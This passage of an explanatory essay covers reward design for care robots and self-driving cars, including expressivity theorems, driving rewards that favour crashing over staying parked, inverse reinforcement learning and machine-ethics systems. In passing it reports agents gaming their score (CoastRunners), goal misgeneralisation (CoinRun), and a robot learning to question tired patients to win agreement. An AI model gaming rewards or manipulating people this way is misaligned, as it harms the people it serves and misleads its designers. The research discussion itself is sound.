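The compromise isn't always the better choice on a single occasion. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary taxi services. One always drops its passengers halfway to their destination. The other completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both make the same average progress towards the destination, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels, because being taken halfway is worth far less than half as much as a complete trip. Whether to compromise between goals or take turns pursuing them therefore depends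 on how much each outcome is worth, which average progress doesn't measure.

### Whether one number can express every goal

If weighted sums can miss a good compromise, a robot may need more than one number. The best-known case for a single number is *Reward is Enough* (2021) by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. In one example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might have to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help. Silver and his co-authors recognised that agents may have several objectives but argued that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of them. They saw methods built for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

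Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case. It is a vector with one entry, so methods for vectors can handle it, but not the reverse. They also give practical reasons to keep objectives separate. A robot that has learned about health and autonomy separately can change its behavior quickly when priorities change. If something goes wrong, its overseers can see which trade-off led to it. They accept that one reward may be enough for some abilities, including imitation and learning facts.

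Sutton's older *reward hypothesis* matters more for the care robot than *Reward is Enough*, which is mainly about where intelligence comes from. The hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether this is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. Formal work has defined the phrase precisely in more than one way, with different results.

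Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who writes a reward to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a partial ranking of courses of events. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of those policies, and no others, earn the highest total. Abel and colleagues prove that each type includes tasks that no reward can express.

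One of their counterexamples resembles taking turns. A robot visits a patient on Monday and Tuesday, and its designers want it to insist on exactly one of the two days, no matter which. The reward depends only on the day and on what the robot does that day.

1. For "insist on Monday, yield on Tuesday" to earn the highest total, insisting must earn at least as much as yielding on Monday, and yielding at least as much as insisting on Tuesday.
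2. For "yield on Monday, insist on Tuesday" to earn the highest total as well, both comparisons must also hold the other way round.
3. So insisting and yielding earn the same on each day, and a robot that insists on both days, or on neither, scores as well as one that takes turns.

The proof relies on a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the robot's latest experience and not on the history. Abel and colleagues also assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions, that the policies involve no chance, and that the discount factor is part of the environment. They don't consider how the reward affects learning. Within these limits the problem seems common. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, no Markov reward could express some of the sets. The share of expressible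 sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The experiment shows that counterexamples are easy to find, but because random tasks aren't the tasks people want, it gives little indication of how often a robot's designers would run into one.

Alice can always find out in a reasonable time whether a reward exists for her task, and if one does, the same procedure constructs it. But even if a task can be expressed by a reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them. A manufacturer who doesn't know which home a robot will enter may therefore be unable to write one reward that suits every home, even if it could write a suitable reward for each home separately.

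Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from a different meaning of "goal". For them a goal is a set of preferences over histories, meaning everything the agent observes and does, and over gambles between histories. A policy is better if, from some point on, the histories it leads to are better. The reward adds up over time, with a discount that may vary from one step to the next. On these assumptions, they prove that a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions:

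- Completeness: for any two histories or gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a designer who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, then a coin toss between X and Z is better than a coin toss between Y and Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
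- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same event at the start of two histories changes the size of the gap between them by the discount factor γ, and nothing else.

The first four conditions are the standard ones of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. These four alone guarantee a single number, but that number may depend on everything that has happened so far. With the fifth condition, a reward for the latest step is enough.

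These conditions determine which attitudes towards policies A, B and C a single reward can express. If a designer likes B best, even better than a coin toss between A and C, the reward can be 1 for an evening of B and 0 for the others, although that is not a weighted sum of health and autonomy. Another designer might rank B above A and above C, but prefer the coin toss to B because the toss gives each value an equal chance. This violates independence, since the average of two numbers that are both lower than B's number can't be higher than it. A designer who wants strict alternation instead of a coin toss violates the fifth condition, because the merit of insisting on Tuesday then depends on what the robot did on Monday. A simple fix for this last case is to include a record of the previous evening in the robot's state, so that the reward can depend on it. Bowling and colleagues report that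 later work resolved the turn-taking counterexample in this way.

Hard limits also cause problems. Suppose the goal is to get as many doses taken as possible while autonomy averages at least 4. B meets the limit and A does not, so B is better than A. Now mix each half and half with C. The mixture of A and C averages 5 for health and 5 for autonomy, while the mixture of B and C averages 2 and 7. Both mixtures meet the limit, but the one with A has the higher health score, so it ranks above the one with B. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that the reward hypothesis does not cover some constrained goals. A ban that applies on every occasion, such as never touching the patient, is easier to handle, because the designer can remove the action from the robot's options.

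The theorem supports using a single reward even when there are several goals, because having several goals violates none of its five conditions. Bowling and colleagues consider an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If its designer can rank every pair of outcomes and gambles, and the rankings are consistent in the required ways, a suitable reward exists and an efficient procedure constructs it. But the theorem takes the ranking as given. Health, autonomy and a complete description of the evening do not supply a ranking, so step 4 holds until somebody provides one, after which a single signal can be enough.

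### What driving rewards implied about crashes

Research on autonomous driving shows what can happen when engineers specify a reward without first ranking the outcomes. Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning, including all 13 they had found at leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten closely, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them, because only one of the ten fully described the problem its learner had to solve.

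For nine of the ten reward functions, the total reward could be calculated for two simple drives, one in which the car stays parked and one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The crash had the higher total under seven of the nine. This can easily happen when a reward function gives points for progress. If a full trip earns 10 points and a crash loses 4, a car that crashes halfway ends with 5 − 4 = 1 point, while the parked car has 0.

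Ranking the parked car above the crash is a minimal requirement, so Knox and colleagues also asked how much risk each reward would accept. They looked for the success rate p at which driving earns as much on average as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

G is the total reward for a drive. Suppose a parked car gets 0, a successful trip 10 and a crash −40. If p is the probability of a successful trip, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward at p = 0.8, or four successful trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, the car covers 45 kilometres per crash. Any car that covers more than this has a higher expected reward for driving than for staying parked.

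Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk teenagers' crash rate roughly, by applying a 37-fold increase in risk to the rate for that age group, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game and shouldn't be held to road standards.

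The engineers were trying to get cars to learn at all, and a heavy penalty for crashes makes that harder, so their choice of penalty does not mean they thought such crash rates acceptable. In the example above, demanding about 100,000 kilometres per crash would take a penalty of 100,000 points, compared with a reward of 10 for a successful trip. A car that crashes often early in training would then do best by never moving. *DriveMind* (2025) describes this outcome in comparison systems whose rewards contained only penalties, where the trained cars settled at speeds close to zero. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

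How the engineers chose their weights also helps explain the result. All eight teams that described their method to Knox and colleagues had picked some reward terms, trained a car and adjusted the reward until the car drove acceptably. The same method worked for the badminton robot, but a bad swing is much easier to see than the crash rate a reward permits. That rate affects the car's behaviour only when progress and safety conflict, which may rarely happen in a short test.

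Later work has made the rewards more detailed without removing the problem. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, still found many hand-set collision penalties. The simplest are the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. They also found conflicting reward terms, such as a penalty for hard braking, which improves comfort but may discourage an emergency stop. They call for rewards that account for the driving context and can resolve conflicts between objectives.

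The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) distinguishes between victims. A successful trip earns 25 points, hitting another vehicle loses 10 and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist loses 15. If a parked car gets 0, these numbers alone would favour driving even if only 38% of trips succeeded and all the rest hit a pedestrian, a trade-off that hardly anyone would defend. The full reward also has terms for speed and progress, and safe reinforcement learning usually limits risk by means other than the reward, so the trained car may be far more careful than this.

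Other researchers have changed the way the terms combine. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that an ordered hierarchy of objectives suits driving better than treating them all alike. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies the reward for progress by six factors for driving quality, including lane position, speed and time to collision. Five of the factors can't fall below 0.1, and the sixth, for comfort, can't fall below 0.5, so bad driving shrinks the reward for progress but never turns it negative. If the car crashes or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre, the whole 3.2-second stretch gets a reward of −5. Because the factors are multiplied, comfort can't fully make up for danger. The engineers still had to choose the minimum values and the −5 penalty.

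Sisask (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, goes further and draws most of the weights at random to fill the simulator with varied traffic. Each simulated driver receives its own weights as inputs, so some put avoiding collisions above everything else, while others largely ignore collisions and concentrate on keeping to the centre of the lane. The reckless drivers have learned their own objective just as the careful ones have, so deciding which of them should be on the road requires a judgement from outside the training.

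### Values without a common scale

Tuning, multiplying and ranking all assume that someone can compare a crash with a late arrival, or a missed dose with an overridden refusal. Some comparisons may have no answer. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) discusses this possibility, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang. She observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Happiness and justice might share no respect in which one could outweigh the other.

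Values are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures them both, and *incomparable* if neither is better and they aren't equally good either. The completeness condition strictly requires only a ranking, so it rules out incomparability but not incommensurability, though Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan read it as ruling out both. People often rank things that share no unit. For example, a patient may be sure that she would rather skip tonight's vitamin pill than be nagged about it, even though she has no measure of nagging. If she can also rank all the gambles, and her rankings meet the five conditions, a common scale can be built from them. Incomparability is the more serious obstacle because it leaves gaps in the ranking.

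A gap differs from indifference. Suppose a daughter can't decide whether her mother would be better off at home, with more freedom, or in a nursing home, with better care. If she thought the two exactly equal, any small improvement to one, such as free afternoon tea at the nursing home, would settle the matter. The tea obviously doesn't settle it. One explanation is that the options are incomparable. Another is that one of them is better and she doesn't yet know which. Her hesitation would look the same in either case, so it can't show which explanation is right.

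Institutions do find working exchange rates between things that seem to have none. Knox and colleagues note that the penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, lost time and even imprisonment, with no obvious conversion between them, and they propose money as a common unit for driving rewards. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure used to price small risks of death. At that rate, removing a one-in-100,000 chance of death is worth $116 per person. Officials can use the figure to compare the benefit of a safer junction with its cost, without a theory of what a life is worth. Overriding a patient's refusal would be harder to price, since she may reasonably think she should not have to pay for the right to refuse.

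Whatever philosophers decide, the robot at the bedside will repeat the reminder, drop the subject, call a nurse or do nothing, and even doing nothing affects health and autonomy. On this view, the search for a common scale is irrelevant, because any agent that acts reveals a trade-off. Knox and colleagues' calculations support this, since they could infer an acceptable crash rate from rewards whose designers had never stated one.

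The reply is right that the robot can't avoid a trade-off, but the trade-off may not amount to an exchange rate. If the care robot uses a weighted sum and follows A, its designers can infer that health has at least half the weight, but if it follows B, they can't infer any weights, because no weighted sum would have chosen B. A revealed trade-off also doesn't have to be anyone's considered view. The driving rewards implied crash rates that their designers would presumably have rejected if they had calculated them.

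Vamplew and colleagues therefore want an agent to recognise when it faces a trade-off it has not met before, and to pass the decision to a person. Their example is an automated factory where a parrot gets loose. The control system identifies an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damage to the product, so it calls a supervisor or shuts down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has no time to do either. It has to act at once, and people can only judge afterwards whether it did what they would have wanted.

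## Goal ambiguity and the choice of training scenarios

*Goal ambiguity* occurs when a robot's training evidence fits two or more goals equally well. It differs from a conflict between known goals, as when the designers of a care robot want it to promote both health and autonomy but have not decided how to trade one off against the other. If the designers could tell the robot everything they want, the ambiguity would disappear, but they would still have to settle any conflict between health and autonomy.

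Step 4 of the argument is that in such situations the learning signal no longer determines what the robot should do. For ambiguous goals, this is true as long as all the evidence comes from situations where the goals agree. Adding a few well-chosen situations where they disagree can resolve the ambiguity.

### One refusal against a thousand requests

Suppose the robot learns by watching a nurse give a patient her evening medicine. The designers think the nurse has one of two goals, "do what the patient asks" or "protect the patient's health", and at first they consider both equally likely. In other words, the odds are 1 to 1. After each evening, the robot updates the odds with this rule:

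odds after = odds before × (chance of the nurse's action under "do what she asks" ÷ chance under "protect her health")

The part in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. On an ordinary evening, the patient asks for the medicine that is due and the nurse hands it over. Both goals make this equally likely, so the ratio is 1, and multiplying by it leaves the odds at 1 to 1, even after a thousand such evenings. By then the robot may predict the nurse perfectly on evenings like these, but it has learned nothing about which of the two goals she has.

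Then the patient refuses one evening, and the nurse accepts the refusal. The designers judge that a nurse who does what the patient asks would accept it with probability 0.9, and a nurse who protects the patient's health would accept it with probability 0.1. The ratio is 9, so the odds move from 1:1 to 9:1 in favor of "do what she asks", a probability of 90%. If the designers had started out thinking the health goal was four times as likely, the same observation would have moved the odds from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of about 69%.

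A large dataset can still separate two goals if they differ slightly in every case. If the data from each of the thousand evenings were 1% more likely under one goal than the other, the full dataset would multiply the odds of that goal by about 21,000. But the designers could trust that figure only if they could predict nurses' behavior to within 1%, which nobody can do.

The rule also compares only the goals on the list. Suppose the refused pill was a vitamin, and a week later the patient refuses her insulin and the nurse keeps trying to persuade her. The second refusal has a ratio of 1/9, which returns the odds to 1 to 1, although the two evenings strongly suggest that neither goal is right. A third goal, "respect a refusal unless it risks serious harm", gives each of the nurse's actions a probability of 0.9, so the chance of both is 0.81, compared with 0.09 under either of the original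 goals. If all three goals were equally likely at the start, the third now has a probability of 82%.

Designers can use the same reasoning to choose scenarios before collecting evidence. The following table shows what a nurse would do under each of three simple goals.

| Evening | "Do what she asks" | "Protect her health" | "Keep to the schedule" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asks for the dose that is due | Give it | Give it | Give it |
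| She refuses the dose that is due | Accept | Persuade | Persuade |
| She asks for an extra dose | Give it | Withhold it | Withhold it |
| She asks for the dose that is due, but she is vomiting and her doctor has said to skip it when ill | Give it | Withhold it | Give it |

The refused dose separates "do what she asks" from the other two goals, and the evening of illness separates "protect her health" from the other two. If the nurse acts as the table predicts, those two evenings are enough to identify her goal. The extra dose divides the goals in the same way as the refusal, so it can only confirm the result of the refusal. A scenario is useful when rival goals lead to different actions. Designers can write such scenarios deliberately, drawing on value conflicts like those in the RobotValues scenarios for household robots.

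### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy given a reward, while *inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal and developed three algorithms for finding one. Two need the whole policy, and the third works from a limited number of recorded runs. All three must deal with degeneracy, Ng and Russell's term for the fact that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal.

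The simplest example, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes anything the nurse does optimal. Early algorithms avoided this by choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. On an ordinary evening, a reward of 1 for granting a request gives the nurse's action a margin of 1 over withholding the medicine, while the zero reward gives it no margin. But a reward of 1 for a dose taken on time also gives a margin of 1, so the margin still doesn't show whether the nurse is following the request or the schedule.

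Some of this non-uniqueness is harmless. For example, doubling every reward does not change which policy is best. The harmful kind can disappear if the observer sees optimal behaviour in enough different environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that when a demonstrator chooses better actions more often but with some randomness, an observer can identify the reward from demonstrations in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. Changing the discount factor helps show whether a person values an outcome for itself or for what it leads to later.

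These results assume that the demonstrator is rational, or irrational in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns her wants into behaviour, including her biases and mistakes. An observer who knows her policy π perfectly looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π. Behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward, because every possible reward fits with a planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

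At least four explanations therefore fit everything the nurse does:

- She wants the patient to have her way and acts sensibly on that wish.
- She wants nothing in particular and acts from habit.
- She wants, at each moment, exactly the action she takes.
- She wants the patient not to have her way and gets every decision backwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the last three, even though most people would dismiss them as contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The habit explanation needs little more than a description of what the nurse does, so it is among the shortest. A realistic explanation is longer because it must describe her actual biases, such as forgetfulness or putting off unpleasant tasks. The backwards explanation is about as long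 as the realistic one, since it only reverses the reward and the way the planner uses it.

Program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term without an agreed definition. Watching the nurse in more situations would not help either, because a planner can be irrational in a different way in each one. If a robot cannot rule out any reward, then for any policy it follows, some reward would make it lose at least half of the maximum possible loss.

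They conclude that the robot needs a "normative assumption", meaning an assumption about what people want or how they go wrong that can't be learned from observation alone. People evidently share many of these, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. For example, if a nurse reaches for the wrong bottle and then puts it back, people assume she made a mistake, not that she briefly wanted to poison the patient.

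The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the medicine example depend on such an assumption. Suppose the designers learn that the nurse has twelve other patients to see and sometimes gives up early. They might raise the chance that a nurse who wants to protect patients' health accepts a refusal from 0.1 to 0.45, which cuts the likelihood ratio from 9 to 2. If they think she would accept refusals as often as a nurse who does what patients ask, the ratio is 1, and accepting a refusal is no longer evidence for either goal.

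The theorem is a serious objection to learning goals from behaviour alone. It is a weaker objection to bottom-up methods in general, because Wallach, Franklin and Allen's definition lets designers use prior theory to specify the task. A designer who tells the robot to ignore obvious slips is using such a theory, and the robot can still learn the rest.

### When the training goal and the learned goal come apart

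The best-known experiments on goal ambiguity used video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards agents for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping skilfully over the obstacles. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

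The reward for the coin in CoinRun was correct throughout. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Armstrong and Mindermann mention, an agent scored highly by crashing round in circles without finishing the course, so the fault was in the score itself. Checking the reward would have exposed the problem in CoastRunners but not in CoinRun.

The CoinRun agents also didn't split evenly between the two goals. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they started, and for a neural network the starting odds depend on what it learns most easily. Running right is probably easier to learn than recognising a coin. Nobody had chosen that preference, and the training levels didn't correct it. When Langosco and colleagues randomised the coin's position in a small share of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often.

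Robots that follow written instructions have a similar problem. A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou et al., 2025) tested several of these models on altered versions of LIBERO, a popular set of simulated household tasks. Models that had succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original tasks failed completely on the altered ones. Some made the same grasping movement even when an irrelevant object replaced the target, and meaningless instructions did not change what they did. In the original scenes, following the instruction had led to the same result as repeating the movement that belonged to the scene.

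This is good evidence that the training scenes were ambiguous but weaker evidence of a wrong goal. Running past a coin to the end of a level takes skill, which suggests that the agent is pursuing a goal, whereas a robot arm that repeats a memorised grasp may not be pursuing one.

A care robot could make the CoinRun mistake for a long time without anyone noticing. If it has learned "keep to the schedule" instead of "protect the patient's health", it will behave well every evening until she falls ill.

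### How machine ethics built its cases

Researchers in machine ethics have trained programs on moral cases since the 2000s, usually on small sets that they wrote or selected themselves. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor, built a neural network called the Moral Case Classifier. Each case involves two people, Jack and Jill, and one of two actions, killing or allowing to die. There are six possible motives and eight possible consequences. The network receives a case one phrase at a time and keeps a record of its earlier processing. It is trained to output 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible one.

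In simulations published in 2013, Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. He labelled it permissible to allow someone to die in order to escape an imposed burden, but impermissible to kill for the same reason. The training set had only four cases of each kind, but the network classified all 33 test cases of each kind in line with those labels. These pairs are separating scenarios because the burden is the same and only the action differs. They count against a rule such as "anything is permissible if it frees someone from a burden".

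The correct labels did not determine how the network weighted the two considerations. Guarini analysed its internal activity and found that killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. Only the final stage classified it as impermissible. He explains this by saying that freedom from the burden outweighs killing at the earlier stage, and that the balance reverses at the output. Another network might fit the same 59 labels with a different balance and classify a new case differently.

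The closest real counterpart to the pill-reminder example is a robot that the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson programmed and describe in *Robot Be Good* (2010). They gave their program cases in which people had already decided which action was right, and from these it derived a principle for balancing three duties: to secure the benefit of the medicine, to prevent harm, and to respect the autonomy of a patient whom they assume to be a competent adult. Under this principle, a robot should challenge the patient's decision if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. This is close to the goal of respecting a refusal unless it risks serious harm. A robot following the principle would probably accept a refusal of the vitamin but keep asking about the insulin.

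They then installed the principle in Nao, a small humanoid robot. A physician enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to occur. The physician also enters the greatest benefit the dose could bring and how long it would take to lose that benefit. As time passes, Nao recalculates how well each available action satisfies the three duties. It issues a reminder when the principle favours one, and it emails the physician only if the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

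*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) turned this method into a general tool. An ethicist describes a case by giving each of two actions an integer score for each duty, and says which action is better. The program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one, then searches for thresholds on these differences that reproduce every verdict. In one example, the ethicist decides whether an automated system should take control from a driver. The first four cases show which kinds of evidence change the principle.

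| Case | Better action | Effect on the principle |
|---|---|---|
| The driver changes to a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | Respect for the driver's autonomy is enough to decide |
| The driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | Staying in lane can now override autonomy |
| The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver in control | None |
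| A hay bale is ahead, another vehicle is close behind, and the driver starts to brake | Take control | Preventing a collision can now override autonomy too |

After the lane change, a goal of simply respecting the driver fits all the evidence. The case of the drifting driver rules it out. The hospital trip adds speed and harm to the list of relevant features, but the existing principle already gives the right verdict. After two more cases, one about reckless speeding and one about a person in the road, the finished principle has five alternative clauses.

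The finished principle still doesn't settle conflicts between staying in lane and preventing harm. One clause makes an action preferable if it does at least one point better on staying in lane, and another makes it preferable if it does at least one point better on preventing harm, in both cases regardless of everything else. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, and the system could steer the car back towards the child. Steering back is better on staying in lane and swerving is better on preventing harm, so each action counts as preferable to the other and the principle ranks them as equals. No one would accept that ranking, but none of the six cases set the two goals against each other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything and that more would refine the principle. Adding a case about a swerve would probably fix this gap.

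Five ethicists, including the one who worked on the project, answered 28 questions to evaluate GenEth. The questions covered medication reminders, treatment decisions, search and rescue, and driving. The ethicists' answers matched the program's 123 of 140 times, or 88%. Without the project's own ethicist, who always agreed with the program, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were cases the program had trained on, so the result is weaker evidence of how it handles new situations. The driving questions included all six training cases and only two new ones, neither of which involved a swerve.

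The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment or accept her decision as final. A care robot faces the same choice after a patient refuses. A majority of the ethicists agreed with the program on every question, but the agreement was clearer in the other three areas.

### What the designers had already decided

These systems learned from a few examples to weigh several considerations. For GenEth, Anderson and Anderson chose a method that can learn more than a weighted sum, because their earlier work had shown that fixed weights can't capture how duties interact. But in each case the designers had done much of the specification before any learning began.

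More recently, in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra trained a small neural network on data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. The network predicted respondents' answers with 77% accuracy. The table below compares what the designers gave each of the four systems.

| System | People affected | Options | Features supplied | Source of the right answer |
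|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarini's network | Jack and Jill | Kill or allow to die | Motives and consequences | Guarini's labels |
| Nao | One patient | Remind, accept or notify the physician | Benefit, harm and autonomy | Cases that people had already judged |
| GenEth, driving example | The driver and anyone at risk | Take control or not | Collision, lane, autonomy, speed and harm | Agreement among ethicists |
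| Goel and colleagues' network | Those in each outcome | Two outcomes | Who is affected and how many | Survey answers |

Allen's functional morality requires a machine to detect the morally relevant features of a situation, and none of these systems had to do this. On their website, Machine Ethics, the Andersons describe working out the relevant features and duties from agreed cases before combining them into a principle. A robot in a home would have to tell from a patient's tone of voice whether she was confused, in pain or annoyed. It might learn to do that, but the experiments provide no evidence either way.

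The set of people considered is also fixed in advance. The reminder principle does not account for a daughter who finds the reminders distressing, or for another resident who hears them through the wall. Adding more cases with the same three duties would still leave these people out.

Training scenarios usually offer a short list of options. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, observe that machine ethics has mostly worked with such lists and explain why it is hard to move beyond them. If an energy system can request anything from 0 to 1,000 watt-hours in steps of one, it has 1,001 actions. If it also decides how much energy to buy, it has more than a million. Reminders also vary in time, volume and wording, and a patient who objects to one version might not mind another. A scenario that offers only "remind"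 or "accept" may present a conflict that a gentler reminder could have avoided.

The label is the most contested choice. Guarini says he takes no side on the moral questions behind his cases, which come from the abortion debate, but every training case needs a label, so the network has to learn from one side. Agreement among experts doesn't completely solve this. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, cite research in which professional ethicists were as prone to bias and irrelevant influences as anyone else. They argue that designers therefore need independent ethical principles to judge the training data, and that learning those principles from the same data would be circular.

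This is a different problem from ambiguity, because if every ethicist shares a bias, their answers may clearly identify the wrong goal. The charge of circularity seems too strong, though. Philosophers also test principles against judgements about cases, and reject those whose consequences they can't accept. A designer can do the same with a learned principle, as the example of the swerving driver shows.

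Anderson and Anderson propose that machines should not make decisions in cases where ethicists disagree. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 ethical machines, object that deciding not to act also has a moral dimension, and that people lose whatever good the machine might have done.

How far these systems are bottom-up is also debatable. Chaput and colleagues count GenEth as bottom-up because it learns from ethicists' decisions. GenEth fits the stricter definition in the LIDA paper less well, because it represents every action by the duties that the action satisfies or violates. The Moral Case Classifier fits it better, since its labels and phrases define the task and the network forms its own internal representation.

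### Whether the robot can ask for the missing case

With *active querying*, a robot looks for a situation in which its candidate goals call for different actions and asks someone what to do there, rather than waiting for such a situation to arise. The question can be hypothetical, so the robot can learn what the nurse would do about a missed insulin dose without a patient having to miss one. The help system in Anderson and Anderson's GenEth already suggests what type of case might refine the principle.

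A few well-chosen questions can identify a goal. If each yes-or-no answer is reliable and rules out half the remaining goals, ten answers are enough to pick one goal out of 1,024. Less reliable answers also add up quickly. Three independent answers that point the same way, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, raise even odds to 729 to 1. A person can also correct the robot whenever its behaviour surprises her. This takes less planning, but the robot has to make a mistake before each correction.

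So goal ambiguity alone does not justify moving from step 4 to step 5, because in the medicine example one or two questions would supply the missing evidence.

The robot can only ask about differences it can represent. If its scenarios have no feature for confusion, it will never ask whether confusion matters. GenEth partly remedies this. If an ethicist accepts one refusal and rejects another with identical scores, the program detects the contradiction. If both verdicts are right, the ethicist has to add a feature that separates the cases or score an existing one on a finer scale. The list of features can therefore grow, but only after somebody has entered both cases and judged them differently.

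The robot also needs an assumption about how answers relate to what people want. A patient who says "yes, fine" at the end of a long day may only want the conversation to end. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine may be manipulating people if it pushes them towards situations where they act badly by their own standards. A robot rewarded for quick agreement could learn to ask its questions when the patient is tired.

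People may also give different answers. Suppose the patient says that the robot should accept her refusals and her daughter says that it should not. If the robot treats both answers as evidence about a single goal, the ratios of 9 and 1/9 cancel out and the odds return to 1 to 1, as they did with the vitamin and the insulin. A third goal explained both of the nurse's decisions in that case, but the patient and her daughter may want different things about the same pill. Further questions would clarify what each of them wants, and someone would still have to decide whose answer the robot should follow.

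## Acting on conflicting or missing information

Even when everyone agrees on a robot's goal, the robot may lack the facts it needs to achieve that goal. Suppose a care robot enters a living room at night and finds a resident motionless in his armchair. It should call a nurse if he has collapsed and leave him alone if he is asleep, but its camera and microphone give conflicting evidence.

When a robot is uncertain only about the facts, the learning signal still determines what it should do, because the robot can weigh how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. Step 4 of the argument wrongly implies that the signal fails in this case too. Robots that learn their behavior nevertheless do badly when their inputs conflict, mostly because of how people train them.

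### The motionless resident

The reminder robot could detect the one event its reward depended on, the opening of a box, but this robot has no sensor that detects a collapse directly. Engineers use the term *partial observability* when a robot's sensors do not reveal everything that matters to its choice. The robot can keep a *belief state*, a list of the possible situations with a probability for each. Every new reading changes the probabilities, and the policy maps the belief state to an action.

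Two situations are enough for the man in the armchair, collapsed or asleep. Suppose that when the robot finds a resident motionless, he has collapsed 5% of the time, so the odds of collapse are 1 to 19. The camera shows his head slumped forward, which is 10 times likelier after a collapse than in sleep. The microphone picks up snoring, which is 20 times likelier in sleep. Updating by odds, as with the nurse's goals, gives:

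1/19 × 10 × 1/20 = 1/38

Odds of 1 to 38 are a chance of 1 in 39, or about 2.6%.

Whether a 2.6% chance of collapse justifies calling the nurse depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a missed collapse does 50 units of harm, a needless alarm does 1 and a correct choice does none. If p is the chance of collapse, waiting does 50p units of harm on average and calling does 1 − p. Calling does less harm when p is above 1/51, about 2%, so at 2.6% the robot should call.

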